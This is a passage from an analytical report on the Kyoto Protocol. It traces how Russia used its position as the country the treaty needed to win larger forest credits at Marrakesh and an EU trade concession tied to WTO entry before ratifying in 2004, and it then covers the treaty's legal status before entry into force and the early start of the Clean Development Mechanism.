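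That last consideration seems to have mattered a great deal. Japan received a cap of 13 million tonnes of carbon a year and Canada 12 million, while the fifteen members of the European Union received about 5.2 million between them, including 0.16 million for heavily forested Finland. The agreement does not specify what the 3 per cent was a share of. If it was base-year emissions, Japan and Canada received more than their limits of about 10 million and 5 million tonnes, while Russia's cap of 17.63 million was below its limit of about 25 million.

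### Russia's second round at Marrakesh

Dessai reports that the day after ministers reached the Bonn deal, Russia held up the negotiations for a day because it wanted twice as many credits. Governments carried the dispute over to their next conference, in Marrakesh that autumn, where they were to turn the deal into detailed legal rules.

On 9 November the president of the conference proposed 25 million tonnes a year for Russia, in UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001). A version dated the next day has the same title and document number and almost the same wording, but the figure is 33 million. Both drafts refer to a submission from Russia and describe the change as the correction of an error in the earlier table.

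The conference adopted the higher figure. The main forestry decision, UNFCCC's *Land use, land-use change and forestry* (2001), still lists 17.63 million in its table, with a footnote explaining that a separate decision changed this to 33.00 million. The forestry decision also let any country request a higher cap based on national data, subject to review, but Russia got its increase at once.

The increase was 15.37 million tonnes of carbon a year. One tonne of carbon corresponds to about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so over five years Russia could gain up to 282 million more allowances. Its forests had to absorb the carbon first, but the rules on proving this were lenient. Countries had to report on their forests every year, but poor reporting would not stop them from trading. Dessai calls this a necessary compromise, because Russia apparently could not meet stricter requirements and would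 otherwise have been unable to sell its surplus.

### How far the targets moved

Den Elzen and de Moor (2001), in *The Bonn Agreement and Marrakesh Accords*, an analysis for the Dutch environment ministry, translated the credits into changes in each country's target. Their calculation is:

effective target = (assigned amount per year + forest and land credits per year) ÷ 1990 emissions

For Russia this gives (829.1 + 41.3) ÷ 829.1, or 105 per cent. The amounts are in millions of tonnes of carbon and cover all six gases.

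| | Forest cap after Bonn (Mt of carbon a year) | Forest cap after Marrakesh (Mt of carbon a year) | Kyoto target (% of 1990 emissions) | Target with all credits (% of 1990 emissions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 17.63 | 33.00 | 100.0 | 105.0 |
| Japan | 13.00 | 13.00 | 95.1 | 100.1 |
| Canada | 12.00 | 12.00 | 94.0 | 105.2 |
| Australia | 0.00 | 0.00 | 125.9 | 128.9 |
| All Annex I parties except the United States | 54.5 | 69.9 | 98.0 | 101.7 |

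Australia's figures are so high because its base year includes emissions from land clearing. It gained nothing from the forest-management caps, and its extra 3 points came from other land credits.

The last column assumes that countries used every credit available to them. Russia's 41.3 million tonnes is the sum of its forest cap and 1 per cent of its base-year emissions. That 1 per cent was the most a country could claim from tree-planting projects in developing countries. Russia had a large surplus and no reason to pay for such projects. Without the credits from them, its effective target was 104 per cent.

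McLean and Stone's *The Kyoto Protocol* cites den Elzen and de Moor for a shift in the average target from 96.6 to 101 per cent of 1990 emissions. Den Elzen and de Moor's own figures differ, showing a shift from 96.4 to 100.0 per cent with the United States and from 98.0 to 101.7 without it. On either basis, the credits loosened the targets by a little under 4 points. Without the United States, the forest caps of Russia, Japan and Canada account for about half of the shift, and the increase in Russia's cap at Marrakesh accounts for about half a point.

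The total is quite uncertain. Den Elzen and de Moor estimate the credits at 120 million tonnes of carbon a year without the United States, with a low case of 70 million and a high case of 195 million. Under the same formula, the low and high cases give effective targets of about 100 and 104 per cent.

A later article, *Evaluating the Bonn–Marrakesh agreement*, compares emissions with the base year instead of 1990. It estimates that the decisions on forests and land would leave emissions about half a per cent below the base year, instead of more than 4 per cent below. However, den Elzen and de Moor point out that if the absorbed carbon counts as a real reduction, the total is again more than 4 per cent below. Whether it should count depends on how much of it the forests would have absorbed anyway. I expect that was a large part, since base-year absorption was not subtracted for forest management,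 though the discount partly corrected for this.

The American withdrawal weakened the Protocol far more than the credits did. Dessai cites an earlier estimate by the same Dutch team that the original Protocol would have cut emissions by 755 million tonnes of carbon, and the version agreed at Bonn by only 130 million. The withdrawal accounted for 520 million of the difference and the Bonn deal for the remaining 105 million. Russia's extra credits then reduced the expected cut from 130 million to 115 million.

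### Whether the threshold caused the concessions

*A great ecological power in global climate policy* (2010), a study of Russian newspapers, takes the common view that Russia's decisive role gave it leverage, which it used to negotiate "very benign terms" on forests. This is right only if the treaty needed Russia, other governments believed that Russia might refuse to ratify, and the forest credits exceeded what the data or earlier drafts supported.

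Russia fits well because it was indispensable and got a settled figure reopened and nearly doubled. The official explanation, an error in the table, is hard to reconcile with a correction that grew by a third between two drafts dated a day apart. Russia also had a surplus, so it could not plead hardship.

The loss of American demand made a Russian refusal more credible. Den Elzen and de Moor estimated a price of about 8.50 dollars per tonne of carbon without the United States, and up to 30 dollars if it returned. Russia therefore had much less to lose by staying out than in 1997. It may also have wanted compensation for the fall in the value of its surplus.

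But more allowances were a poor form of compensation, and Russia's concession, though large in tonnes, may have been worth very little money. In the Dutch model, Russia's extra credits pushed the price down by about a dollar. If Russia, Ukraine and the Baltic states sold their whole surplus, their combined income fell from 2.7 to 2.4 billion dollars a year, even though they sold more. They would have earned most by holding back 40 per cent of the surplus, so a larger stock was of little use to them except in later years. For this reason, Dessai found Russia's insistence difficult to understand.

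The case is weaker for Japan and Canada. Japan could have blocked the treaty together with either Canada or Australia, and its hesitation was real. Canada could not have blocked it even with Australia, yet its target loosened by 11 points, more than Russia's or Japan's. The threshold can explain Canada's concession only if other governments expected Canada to act together with Japan or Russia. A simpler explanation is that Canada and Japan faced expensive targets, and the Bonn text openly took into account the effort a country would need to meet its target.

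Countries were also disputing forest credits before any of them had a veto. At The Hague the United States claimed that managing its existing forests saved 300 million tonnes of carbon a year, and Canada and Japan appeared to support it. According to a footnote to the Bonn table, the American figure would have been about 28 million tonnes if the country had taken part. Any agreement that included the United States would probably have contained some forest credits. IISD reports that Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, who led the consultations on forests at Bonn, said negotiators had tried to protect the interests of the United States, the "Big Absent", so that it could join later.

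The conferences also worked by consensus, which gave every government some power to obstruct. A state could evidently win concessions even if it wasn't needed for entry into force. Saudi Arabia had no weight in the emissions threshold, but it got developed countries to accept a duty to report how they were limiting the harm their climate policies did to countries such as oil exporters, which Dessai calls a huge victory.

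McLean and Stone tested the general claim statistically. They predicted how long each country would take to ratify and found no relationship between that prediction and the generosity of its target. But they based the predictions on information available in 1997, so the test could not account for the veto that Russia acquired in 2001. They treat Russia as an apparent exception and describe its threat not to ratify as a strong source of leverage.

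The threshold is therefore the best explanation for the increase in Russia's forest credits at Marrakesh, and a partial one for the terms that Japan and Canada obtained. It does not explain why the Protocol had forest credits at all. The other governments granted Russia the 33 million tonnes without getting its ratification in return, and Russia kept its veto for three more years.

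## Russia's delay, the trade deal with the European Union, and why Russia ratified

Russia had its forest credits by the end of 2001. In April 2002, according to Henry and Sundstrom, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would soon move forward on the Protocol, and Prime Minister Mikhail Kasyanov told the cabinet that the country should ratify it. Russia ratified it two and a half years later.

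### Promises and second thoughts

Kasyanov repeated the promise on 3 September 2002 at the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg, where he told delegates that Russia was preparing its ratification, according to the Irish Times' *Russia expects to ratify Kyoto Protocol in 'very near future'*. He later said that the "very near future" meant "maybe this year", as Lean reported in the New Zealand Herald. Putin said in Moscow, "We intend to ratify," according to Dawn's *UN pact on global warming gets boost*.

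Part of the Russian government was already less sure. A few days before Kasyanov spoke, Mukhamed Tsikanov, a deputy minister of economic development and trade, warned that Russia might not ratify. *Russia*, a study of the domestic ratification process, quotes him as saying that the country was "losing economic reasons to ratify" because of the American position (Buchner and Dall'Olio, 2004).

Russia did not ratify that year, and European governments began to press it to do so. In March 2003 the EU's environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, went to Moscow with the Greek and Italian environment ministers to remind Russia of Kasyanov's promise. A delegation from the European Parliament followed in September. According to Bellona's *Russia Holds Key to Kyoto Ratification* (2003), one of the delegation's leaders, Jorge Moreira da Silva, told colleagues afterwards that Russian representatives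 had hinted broadly that they wanted approval for joining the World Trade Organization (WTO) "as a compensation". Russia had applied to join the WTO, which sets and enforces the rules of world trade, in 1993 and was still negotiating.

Later that month Putin opened a world climate conference in Moscow, which he had proposed two years earlier. Many delegates hoped he would give a date for ratification, but he told them that the government was still studying the question and would decide in line with Russia's national interests. Joke Waller-Hunter, who headed the UN climate secretariat, replied from the same platform that she had hoped for something more specific (*Statement by Joke Waller-Hunter*, 2003).

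Putin also made a remark about fur coats that newspapers around the world repeated and that Lambroschini (2003), in *Russia*, gives in full. He said Russians often claimed, jokingly or seriously, that two or three degrees of warming would do a northern country no harm, since they would spend less on fur coats and harvest more grain. "All that is true," Putin said, but he added that people also had to think about the consequences of climate change. A commentator for edie, an environmental news service, called the speech "masterful in its ambiguity". Most reports described it as a retreat, but a Russian-speaking colleague of the commentator had heard Putin say that Russia was continuing to prepare for ratification.

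Russia continued to send mixed signals into the winter. In early December an economics aide to the Kremlin spoke against the treaty, and the next day Tsikanov corrected him, saying there was no decision "apart from the fact that we are moving towards ratification" (NRDC, *Kremlin Corrects Kyoto Climate Comment, Voices Support for Warming Pact*, 2003).

### Would the target limit Russian growth?

The loudest opponent was Andrei Illarionov, Putin's chief economic adviser, who at various times compared the Protocol to fascism and to Auschwitz. His economic argument concerned Putin's 2003 goal of doubling Russia's output within ten years, which requires growth of about 7 per cent a year. Illarionov argued that growth on this scale would push emissions above their 1990 level, forcing Russia to buy allowances abroad or slow its economy down. In August 2004 his institute published an estimate that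 Russia could grow by no more than 1.25 per cent a year if it was to stay within the 1990 level until 2012.

He also thought the treaty was unfair. By his figures, Russia produced 6 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases and would face a limit, while China produced 13 per cent and would face none, and the United States produced almost a third and had rejected the treaty. He expected later agreements to impose tighter limits, so that even a country that began by selling allowances would end up buying them.

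The growth argument depends on how fast emissions rise with output. At the Moscow conference Putin said that Russia's carbon dioxide emissions were 32 per cent below their 1990 level. They could therefore grow by 47 per cent before returning to that level. If output had doubled in ten years and emissions had kept pace, Russia would have passed the 1990 level in about 2009 and exceeded its allowed five-year total by roughly a tenth, or somewhat less with its forest credits. Illarionov's argument was therefore reasonable if the Russian economy became no more efficient.

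His figure of 1.25 per cent is much harder to defend. Nine years of growth at that rate raise output by only about 12 per cent. For emissions to rise by 47 per cent in the same period, they would have to grow between three and four times as fast as the economy. The recent record pointed the other way. Emissions were about 30 per cent below the 1990 level in 2000 and, by Putin's figure, 32 per cent below it in 2003, after several years of strong growth. (The two figures may not cover the same gases.)

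Most economists who studied the question expected Russia to use less carbon per unit of output. Henry and Sundstrom report that Russian industry emitted 3.8 times as much greenhouse gas per dollar of output as the leading European countries, which left much room for improvement. In a direct reply to Illarionov's institute, economists at Environmental Defense, an American campaign group that favoured ratification, estimated that Russia would reach only 86 per cent of its permitted emissions even if output doubled by 2012. They put the probability of exceeding the target at zero. If the doubling is measured from 2003, their estimate implies that emissions per unit of output would fall by more than a third. That is a large fall, and a probability of zero was too confident for any forecast of this kind.

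Economists at the World Bank, which had less of a stake in the outcome, reached a similar conclusion. Lecocq and Shalizi (2004), in *Will the Kyoto Protocol affect growth in Russia?*, found that Russia would have allowances left over even if its economy grew very fast and its carbon use declined only slowly. They also judged that the possible revenue from selling the surplus far outweighed the other costs of taking part.

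In 2001, estimates of Russia's income from selling allowances ranged from $4 billion to $35 billion a year. They fell sharply after the United States, which would have been the largest buyer, withdrew. By 2004, the consultancy Cambridge Economic Policy Associates expected between $150 million and $2 billion a year. Russia also stood to lose some income as an exporter of oil and gas, because a high price for allowances would tend to reduce demand for both.

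Ratification therefore looked safe and mildly profitable in 2004, where three years earlier it had looked lucrative.

### What the European Union gave up

Every WTO member has to accept a new one, and any member can first demand a separate trade agreement with the applicant. The EU accounted for more than half of Russia's trade, and its main remaining demand concerned natural gas. Russian industry bought gas at home for about a quarter of the price European customers paid. The EU regarded this as an unfair subsidy to Russian manufacturers such as fertiliser makers, whose costs are largely gas.

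In April 2004 the economist Anders Aslund proposed in a newspaper article, *Kyoto could be Russia's ticket to Europe*, that Putin offer ratification and a limited rise in gas prices in exchange for the EU's consent to Russia's WTO membership (Aslund, 2004). Russia and the EU announced a very similar deal at a summit in Moscow on 21 May.

According to *Afspraak met EU brengt Rusland dichter bij lidmaatschap WHO* (2004), a Dutch website's copy of an official summary, Russia promised under the deal to raise the gas price for industrial users in two steps and to keep it high enough to cover costs, profits and investment in new fields. The table compares the agreed prices with the alternatives.

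| | Dollars per 1,000 cubic metres |
|---|---|
| Russian industrial price in May 2004 | 27–28 |
| Agreed price by 2006 | 37–42 |
| Agreed price by 2010 | 49–57 |
| Aslund's proposed compromise (20 per cent a year for five to six years) | about 67–84 |
| Price paid in Western Europe in 2004 | 110 |

The EU had wanted Russia's domestic gas price to match the export price of more than 100 dollars, according to The Economist (2004). It settled for about half of that, to be reached in six years, which was less than the compromise Aslund had suggested. It also dropped its demand that Russia end the export monopoly of Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company. AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004) reports that Russia did offer independent firms access to its pipelines.

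In return the EU got ceilings on Russian tariffs, averaging 7.6 per cent for industrial goods and 13 per cent for farm products, and commitments to open services such as telecommunications and banking. Russia also agreed to reform by 2013 the fees it charged European airlines for flying over Siberia.

The size of the EU's concession depends on what it could have obtained by holding out. The official summary describes the new gas prices as "in line with Russia's own energy strategy", and an economist at a Moscow investment bank told Digges (2004) that Russia had given up only things it was already planning to give up. That makes the deal look generous to Russia. But Aslund, who wanted the bargain, thought the European demand had been weak from the start. He noted Russia's objection that the demand went beyond WTO rules, and argued that transport costs vary too much for there to be a world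 market price for gas that Russia could be told to match. If he was right, the EU would have had to give up part of its demand even without Kyoto.

### What each side said about a link

At the press conference after the signing, Putin himself linked the WTO deal to Kyoto. He said that the EU had "met us halfway" on the WTO, that this was bound to help Moscow's attitude to ratification, and that Russia would now speed up the process. Business Recorder's *Russia gets EU deal on WTO, backs Kyoto* (2004) also reports that he said he could not promise the result because the decision belonged to parliament. He denied that the two sides had struck a formal bargain. A day or so earlier, his envoy to the EU, Sergei Yastrzhembsky, had been more direct, saying that Russia wanted to see its interests satisfied "in different spheres" and giving the WTO as his example.

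EU officials told The Economist that the Russians had never raised Kyoto as a bargaining chip. This is hard to reconcile with what Moreira da Silva had heard in Moscow eight months earlier, although he had spoken to politicians and ministry staff, not trade negotiators.

Alexander Golub of Environmental Defense gave Henry and Sundstrom an account that would reconcile the two. He said his organisation had acted as a go-between, suggesting to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU stopped insisting on world-level gas prices. If so, negotiators on each side could truthfully say that the offer had never come up in their talks. However, Golub's organisation had an interest in claiming credit, and Henry and Sundstrom do not report any confirmation from the Commission.

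The summit did not settle the matter. In June 2004 Valerii Bogomolov, a leading member of the pro-government party, said Putin had told him privately, "Probably we will have to adopt it some time, but neither soon, nor quickly." Illarionov kept up his campaign through the summer. On 30 September the cabinet asked the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, to ratify the protocol.

The remaining steps took five weeks. The Duma approved ratification by 334 votes to 73 on 22 October, and the upper house approved it within five days. Putin signed the law on 5 November, which many histories give as the date of Russia's ratification, and Russia deposited its instrument of ratification with the United Nations on 18 November.

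### Opposition, doubt, income and image

Putin faced no real obstacle in parliament, although he said that ratification was up to it. His party dominated the Duma, and the upper house had become far more loyal to him after he changed how its members were chosen. He could not run for a third consecutive term, so he did not have to worry about re-election. Few voters would have cared anyway. In a 2003 survey of 1,000 people, mostly outside the big cities, 81 per cent had never heard of the Protocol.

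The oil company Yukos and the mining company Norilsk Nickel opposed ratification, while the national electricity company and Gazprom supported it, hoping that foreign partners would pay to modernise their equipment in exchange for emission credits. Ministries took positions according to what they would gain. The economics ministry cooled towards the treaty in 2002, after realising that the energy ministry might run the projects. An official there recalled that the ministries were roughly balanced until Illarionov's attacks silenced the supporters. After Putin announced his decision in 2004, almost all of the ministries turned out to be in favour. Domestic opposition may have made delay easier, but it did not stop Putin from ratifying once he wanted to.

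Putin may also have had honest doubts about the science. Yuri Izrael, one of Russia's best-known climate scientists, questioned whether human emissions caused much warming, and the Academy of Sciences sent Putin a report calling the Protocol scientifically unfounded. More than 250 members of the same academy had signed a petition for ratification. Given such advice, a president with no background in the subject could reasonably have wanted more time. Aleksei Kokorin, who ran the World Wildlife Fund's climate programme in Russia, thought Putin delayed partly because he wanted to assure himself that the Protocol's opponents were wrong.

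Doubt explains some of Russia's delay, but not why it ended when it did. Putin began to speak more favorably of the treaty on the day of the trade agreement with the European Union. Illarionov had not changed his mind, and neither had Izrael, who had asked Putin to revoke Russia's signature and still opposed the treaty after ratification.

Expected income has a similar weakness as an explanation. It was highest before 2001, when Russia did not ratify, and had fallen by at least half by the time it did. Viktor Danilov-Danilian, a former head of Russia's environmental agency, wrote that the money was "of no interest to the authorities", and it was small next to oil revenue. Still, even a small gain is a reason to ratify once other objections have gone. The expected gain also meant that Putin did not have to defend an expensive treaty.

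The remaining explanation is Russia's standing abroad. Shortly before ratification, the economics minister, German Gref, said that the Kremlin saw it mainly as a symbolic gesture to improve the country's image. European leaders raised Kyoto with Putin constantly. The French president, Jacques Chirac, said that future relations between Russia and the EU depended on it, according to Dawn's *Moscow goes back on Kyoto ratification* (2003). Relations with Washington were a reason not to ratify, since ratification would rescue a treaty that President Bush had declared fatally flawed. A Greenpeace campaigner noticed that Putin had begun to backtrack after meeting Bush in 2003. Aslund described the choice as doing a favour for either the EU or the United States, which had little to offer in return at the time.

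### Henry and Sundstrom's interviews

Henry and Sundstrom combined these explanations in the most detailed study of the decision. They interviewed fourteen people in Moscow and Washington, mostly in the summer of 2005, and compared their accounts with press reports and official statements. They concluded that Russia ratified both for its image and for a side payment, meaning a benefit unrelated to the treaty itself. Putin wanted Russia to appear a cooperative partner of Europe. But if that had been his main concern, they argue, he would have ratified soon after promising to in 2002. He waited because other governments were willing to offer something in return, and he let the critics near him go on talking because their attacks kept everyone uncertain about whether Russia would ratify.

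The interviews are good evidence of how ratification looked to people who followed it closely. They show which ministries wavered and why, and they include Golub's story of the go-between, which no official document would contain. They are weaker evidence of Putin's motives. The people Henry and Sundstrom cite by name are campaigners, economists, middle-ranking officials, a Duma deputy and the head of a business lobby. None belonged to Putin's inner circle or negotiated for the EU. Many had worked for ratification and were explaining a success after the event.

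Interviews like these also cannot show whether Russia ratified for its image or for gains at the WTO, because pleasing the EU improved both its reputation in Europe and its WTO prospects. Later writers mostly include both motives. Chepurina (2012), in *What's behind Russia's climate policy?*, says that Russia "apparently" exchanged ratification for support at the WTO, and Tynkkynen (2014), in *Russia and Global Climate Politics*, stresses national pride and great-power status alongside political and economic benefits.

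### McLean and Stone's statistical test

In *The Kyoto Protocol*, McLean and Stone examined why some countries ratified earlier than others. They tested the well-known theory of "two-level games", which holds that governments bargain abroad and at home at the same time. A government that faces a hard fight over ratification can use it to get better terms. If Kyoto followed this pattern, countries with generous targets should have ratified sooner, and countries likely to struggle to ratify should have received more generous targets.

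They measured how generous the Protocol was to each country by its "effective quota", its permitted emissions minus the emissions they forecast for 2010. A country with a positive quota would have allowances to sell. Their model predicts a Russian surplus of 520 million tonnes of carbon dioxide under the original Protocol and 615 million after the forest credits. The average country with a target had a predicted shortfall of 23 million tonnes before the credits and 10 million after.

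They analysed the timing of ratification with a duration model, which estimates how likely a country that has not yet ratified is to do so at any given moment. The model expresses each influence as a hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means a country is twice as likely to ratify at that moment as an otherwise similar country, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The numbers in brackets are z-statistics, and values above about 2 or below about -2 are unlikely to arise by chance.

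| | All countries (7,761 observations) | Countries with targets (1,906 observations) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective quota after Kyoto | 1.00 (−0.64) | 1.00 (0.07) |
| Effective quota after Marrakesh | 1.00 (−0.76) | 1.00 (0.03) |
| EU member | 2.84 (2.89) | 36.26 (2.93) |
| EU applicant, first group | 2.91 (2.43) | 22.15 (2.65) |
| EU applicant, second group | 2.47 (2.98) | 21.56 (2.98) |
| Parliamentary system | 1.39 (1.44) | 8.33 (3.68) |
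| Government one point further right | 1.08 (0.63) | 0.27 (−2.08) |

EU members and applicants ratified much sooner than other countries, but countries' quotas did not predict when they ratified. Among countries with targets, those with parliamentary systems ratified faster and those with right-wing governments ratified more slowly, so domestic politics also affected the timing.

Quotas are in thousands of tonnes, a unit so small that the ratio would round to 1.00 even if quotas mattered, so the z-statistics are the evidence to use. The ratio of 36 for EU members is very imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 3 to 400. The fifteen members also deposited their ratifications on the same day in May 2002, so the model counts what was largely one joint decision as fifteen separate ones.

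McLean and Stone also tried to explain the quotas. A country's expected delay in ratifying made no difference to its quota, but applicants for EU membership accepted much tighter quotas, by about 295 million tonnes a year for the first group. They read this as a sign of the EU's power over countries that wanted to join. The comparison is fragile. Because the model has a separate term for formerly communist countries, it in effect compares the applicants with formerly communist countries that had targets and were not applying, which can only be Russia, Ukraine and Croatia. Russia and Ukraine had enormous surpluses for reasons that had little to do with the EU.

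The statistical results provide very little evidence about Russia's decision. The data stop in 2003, so Russia appears in them only as a country that had not ratified. Russia was also the only country outside the EU whose ratification was indispensable, and the model has no variable for that. An average over many countries can show that most of them did not trade ratification for better terms without ruling out that Russia did.

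McLean and Stone recognised this, and added a comparison of Russia with Poland. Poland also had a generous target, because its official cut of 6 per cent was measured from a year before its industry collapsed and amounted to an increase of 15.5 per cent over 1990. It too could have bargained, but it was applying to join the EU, which required applicants to ratify every environmental treaty to which the EU was a party. Poland ratified in December 2002 without getting anything extra, and the European Commission later made it cut its planned allowances for 2005 to 2007 by 16.5 per cent. Russia, which was not an applicant, held out and won a concession on trade. McLean and Stone argue that the EU supplied the decisive incentive in both countries, by offering membership to Poland and dropping its objections at the WTO for Russia.

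The contrast between Poland and Russia has a second explanation. Poland's share of the counted emissions, unlike Russia's, was too small to block the treaty, so Poland would have had far less bargaining power even if it had had no interest in joining the EU. Because the two countries differed in both their ties to the EU and their share of emissions, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered more.

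### The case for hold-up

The claim that Russia held the Protocol hostage combines several smaller claims:

1. The Protocol could not enter into force without Russia.
2. The EU wanted it in force badly enough to pay.
3. The EU believed that Russia might otherwise refuse, or delay for a long time.
4. The EU eased its terms on the WTO for this reason.
5. What Russia obtained was worth more to it than taking part would cost.

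The first claim is a matter of arithmetic and was true from March 2001. The repeated missions to Moscow and the EU's readiness to link the trade deal to ratification are good evidence for the second. By late 2003, some governments were saying they would keep to the Protocol's terms whatever Russia did. That should have made them less willing to offer Russia concessions, but none of them treated it as an equal substitute for the Protocol's entry into force.

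The fourth is the weakest. The EU's position softened sharply, and Putin linked the softening to Kyoto within hours. But the EU had its own reasons to want Russia in the WTO. According to a news report republished by IATP, both sides called Russian membership by the end of 2004 "possible and desirable" at a summit in November 2003, before any new promise on Kyoto. A European trade official told RFE/RL that Russian officials had also accepted "in principle" that domestic energy prices would rise, leaving only how high and how fast to settle. Kyoto probably explains why the EU accepted such a low price level so quickly, but it is much less likely to explain why the two sides reached an agreement at all.

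The fifth is easy to satisfy, because taking part cost Russia almost nothing. But this also leads to the best objection to the whole argument. If ratifying was safe and mildly profitable, refusing would have hurt Russia, so its threat to refuse was not very believable. On this view, Russia was bluffing, and the EU could have waited instead of making concessions for a ratification it would have gotten anyway.

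The objection is strong against a threat never to ratify, but weaker against a threat to delay. The targets applied only from 2008, so Russia could put off ratifying in 2003 or 2004 without losing any allowances, though it risked losing some early investment to countries that were ready sooner. Each year of delay hurt the EU more, because it was preparing its industry for limits under a treaty that might never bind anyone. Putin's private remark that Russia would have to ratify some time, but not soon, fits this position. The EU also could not be certain that Russia saw its interests as the World Bank did. Because Putin's chief economic adviser was comparing the treaty to Auschwitz, a refusal on mistaken grounds was a real possibility, whether or not Putin shared that view.

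Hold-up does not explain why Russia kept its side of the arrangement. The EU signed in May, and Russia's pledge had no date and no penalty. A government interested only in extracting concessions could have taken this one and asked for another. The most likely reasons Russia did not are concern for its reputation in Europe and the lack of any serious cost to ratifying. Most plausibly, then, Putin was inclined to ratify from 2002 onwards, delayed because Russia's indispensable position made waiting worthwhile, and saw the trade agreement as a good time to go ahead.

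The EU's concession did not bring Russia into the WTO quickly. The EU could withdraw only its own objections, and Russia still had to satisfy the other members, including the United States, which wanted a crackdown on pirated software and music. The EU's trade commissioner, Pascal Lamy, thought Russia unlikely to join before 2006. Russia became the WTO's 156th member in August 2012, as the European Commission's *EU welcomes Russia's WTO accession after 18 years of negotiations* (2012) records. By then the Protocol had been in force for seven and a half years, and the period covered by its first targets had four months left.

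## What the Protocol could and could not do before 2005

A treaty is dormant when governments have adopted and signed it but it has not yet entered into force. The Kyoto Protocol was dormant for seven years and two months after its adoption. Under international law, signatories must not defeat a dormant treaty's purpose, and governments can agree to apply it early. Neither rule helped Kyoto much. Governments prepared for the Protocol mainly through the climate convention, which was already in force, and through their own laws.

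### The duty not to defeat a treaty

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention obliges a signatory not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose. Rydberg (2024), in *Deciphering Interim Obligations Under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention*, explains that this duty is also customary law, so it binds states that never joined the Vienna Convention, such as the United States.

Article 18 only requires a signatory to avoid conduct that would make the treaty pointless. In a standard example that legal scholars at Harvard gave in 1935, a state signs a promise not to fortify a place on its border, then builds forts there before it ratifies. According to Rydberg, no court or tribunal has found a state in breach of Article 18.

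A signatory can end the duty by making clear that it does not intend to join. The United States did this in May 2002 for the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. It told the UN Secretary-General in a note that it would not become a party and that its signature therefore created no legal obligations.

The United States never sent such a note about Kyoto. When a campaigner asked for one, Under Secretary of State Paula Dobriansky replied that the administration had already made its position "clear and unambiguous". Rydberg thinks that repeated public statements may be enough, but calls the example problematic because other states must be able to tell when the duty has ended.

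The duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose before it enters into force hardly mattered for Kyoto. The targets limited emissions from 2008 to 2012, so a signatory whose emissions rose in 2002 made its own target harder to meet but did not make the treaty pointless. Article 18 also does not oblige anyone to ratify, so neither the American refusal nor Russia's delay was a breach. The duty protects a treaty best when a single act could destroy the treaty's subject matter, but greenhouse gas emissions build up gradually from millions of sources.

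### Provisional application

Provisional application means applying all or part of a treaty by agreement before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. It creates much stronger obligations than Article 18 does, because a state is bound by the provisions it applies provisionally and is normally responsible for any breach.

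Russia learned this from the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in the energy industry. It signed in December 1994, applied the treaty provisionally and never ratified it. A shareholder in the oil company Yukos brought a claim, and arbitrators held in November 2009 that the treaty had bound Russia even without ratification. By then Russia had given notice that it would not join, which ended provisional application from 19 October 2009.

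Russia's exit also shows the weakness of provisional application. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state applying it provisionally can stop by giving notice, whereas a state that has ratified it usually has to follow its withdrawal rules. Governments seldom use provisional application. A communication from the United Nations cites an estimate that it has covered only 3 per cent of the treaties registered since 1945.

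Provisional application can spread quickly if it is the default. In July 1994 governments adopted an agreement on deep-seabed mining. If it was not in force by 16 November, it would apply provisionally from that date to every state that had consented to its adoption and had not opted out. Of the 153 acts of provisional application that the United Nations registered that year, 113 concerned this agreement.

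Kyoto had no clause on provisional application, and its negotiators did not agree to apply the targets early. Early application would have changed little before 2008, when the targets began, and would have removed the assurance that the weight condition gave governments.

### The rulebook

The Protocol left many of its rules to a meeting of its parties, which could not take place until the Protocol entered into force. The Conference of the Parties to the climate convention therefore drafted the rules for that meeting to adopt later. In 1998 it set a deadline of 2000, which it missed at The Hague, and it finished most of the work at Marrakesh in November 2001.

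UNFCCC's *Compendium of draft decisions forwarded for adoption* (2005) collects nineteen of these drafts, on subjects including emissions trading, the accounting of allowances, and national reports and their expert review. Ten date from Marrakesh, and governments added the other nine between 2002 and 2004. The main rules were therefore ready three years before Russia ratified.

The conference later amended four of the drafts, including the forestry decision. It changed that decision's table of national caps first for Russia and then to add Croatia.

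Drafting in advance saved a great deal of time once the Protocol was in force. The parties first met in Montreal on 28 November 2005. Two days later they adopted 21 decisions as a package, according to *COP/MOP 1 Adopts the Marrakesh Accords*, a report from IISD's conference news service, Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Governments had spent about seven years writing those decisions.

The drawback was that every member of the climate convention could help draft the Protocol's rules, including states that had not ratified it and might never do so. The convention's members had never agreed on a voting rule and decided by consensus, so the United States and Russia had as much say over those rules as countries that had already accepted Kyoto's targets.

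### The early start of the Clean Development Mechanism

Governments went beyond drafting and started the Clean Development Mechanism, the Protocol's scheme for earning credits from projects in developing countries.

The legal basis is UNFCCC's *Modalities and procedures for a clean development mechanism* (2001), a decision taken at Marrakesh to give the scheme a "prompt start". The conference took on the role of the meeting of the parties, which did not yet exist, and arranged to elect an executive board at the same session. The board was to begin work at once, approving the firms that would check projects and writing simpler rules for small projects. Once the Protocol was in force, its parties would replace any board member whose country had not ratified it, and would be asked to "confirm, and give full effect to" everything done in the meantime.

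The decision also protected investors who had started projects early. A project begun between the start of 2000 and the decision's adoption in November 2001 could earn credits for reductions made before registration, provided its developers applied for registration by the end of 2005. Later projects could earn credits only for reductions made after registration.

The Clean Development Mechanism's work before the Protocol was in force looks much like provisional application, although the conference relied on its own authority under the climate convention and did not use the term. Lawyers have argued that the signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention implicitly agreed to apply parts of it provisionally when they set up a commission to do some of the future organisation's work before the treaty was in force. The same reasoning would fit the Clean Development Mechanism.

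Investors were slower to act than the board, which was still waiting for its first request in April 2004, according to UNFCCC's *Clean Development Mechanism ready to register first projects* (2004). The board registered the first project on 18 November 2004, by coincidence the same day Russia's ratification arrived. UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol’s Clean Development Mechanism takes off* (2004) describes this project as a scheme to capture methane from a landfill in the Brazilian state of Rio de Janeiro, equivalent to cutting 670,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

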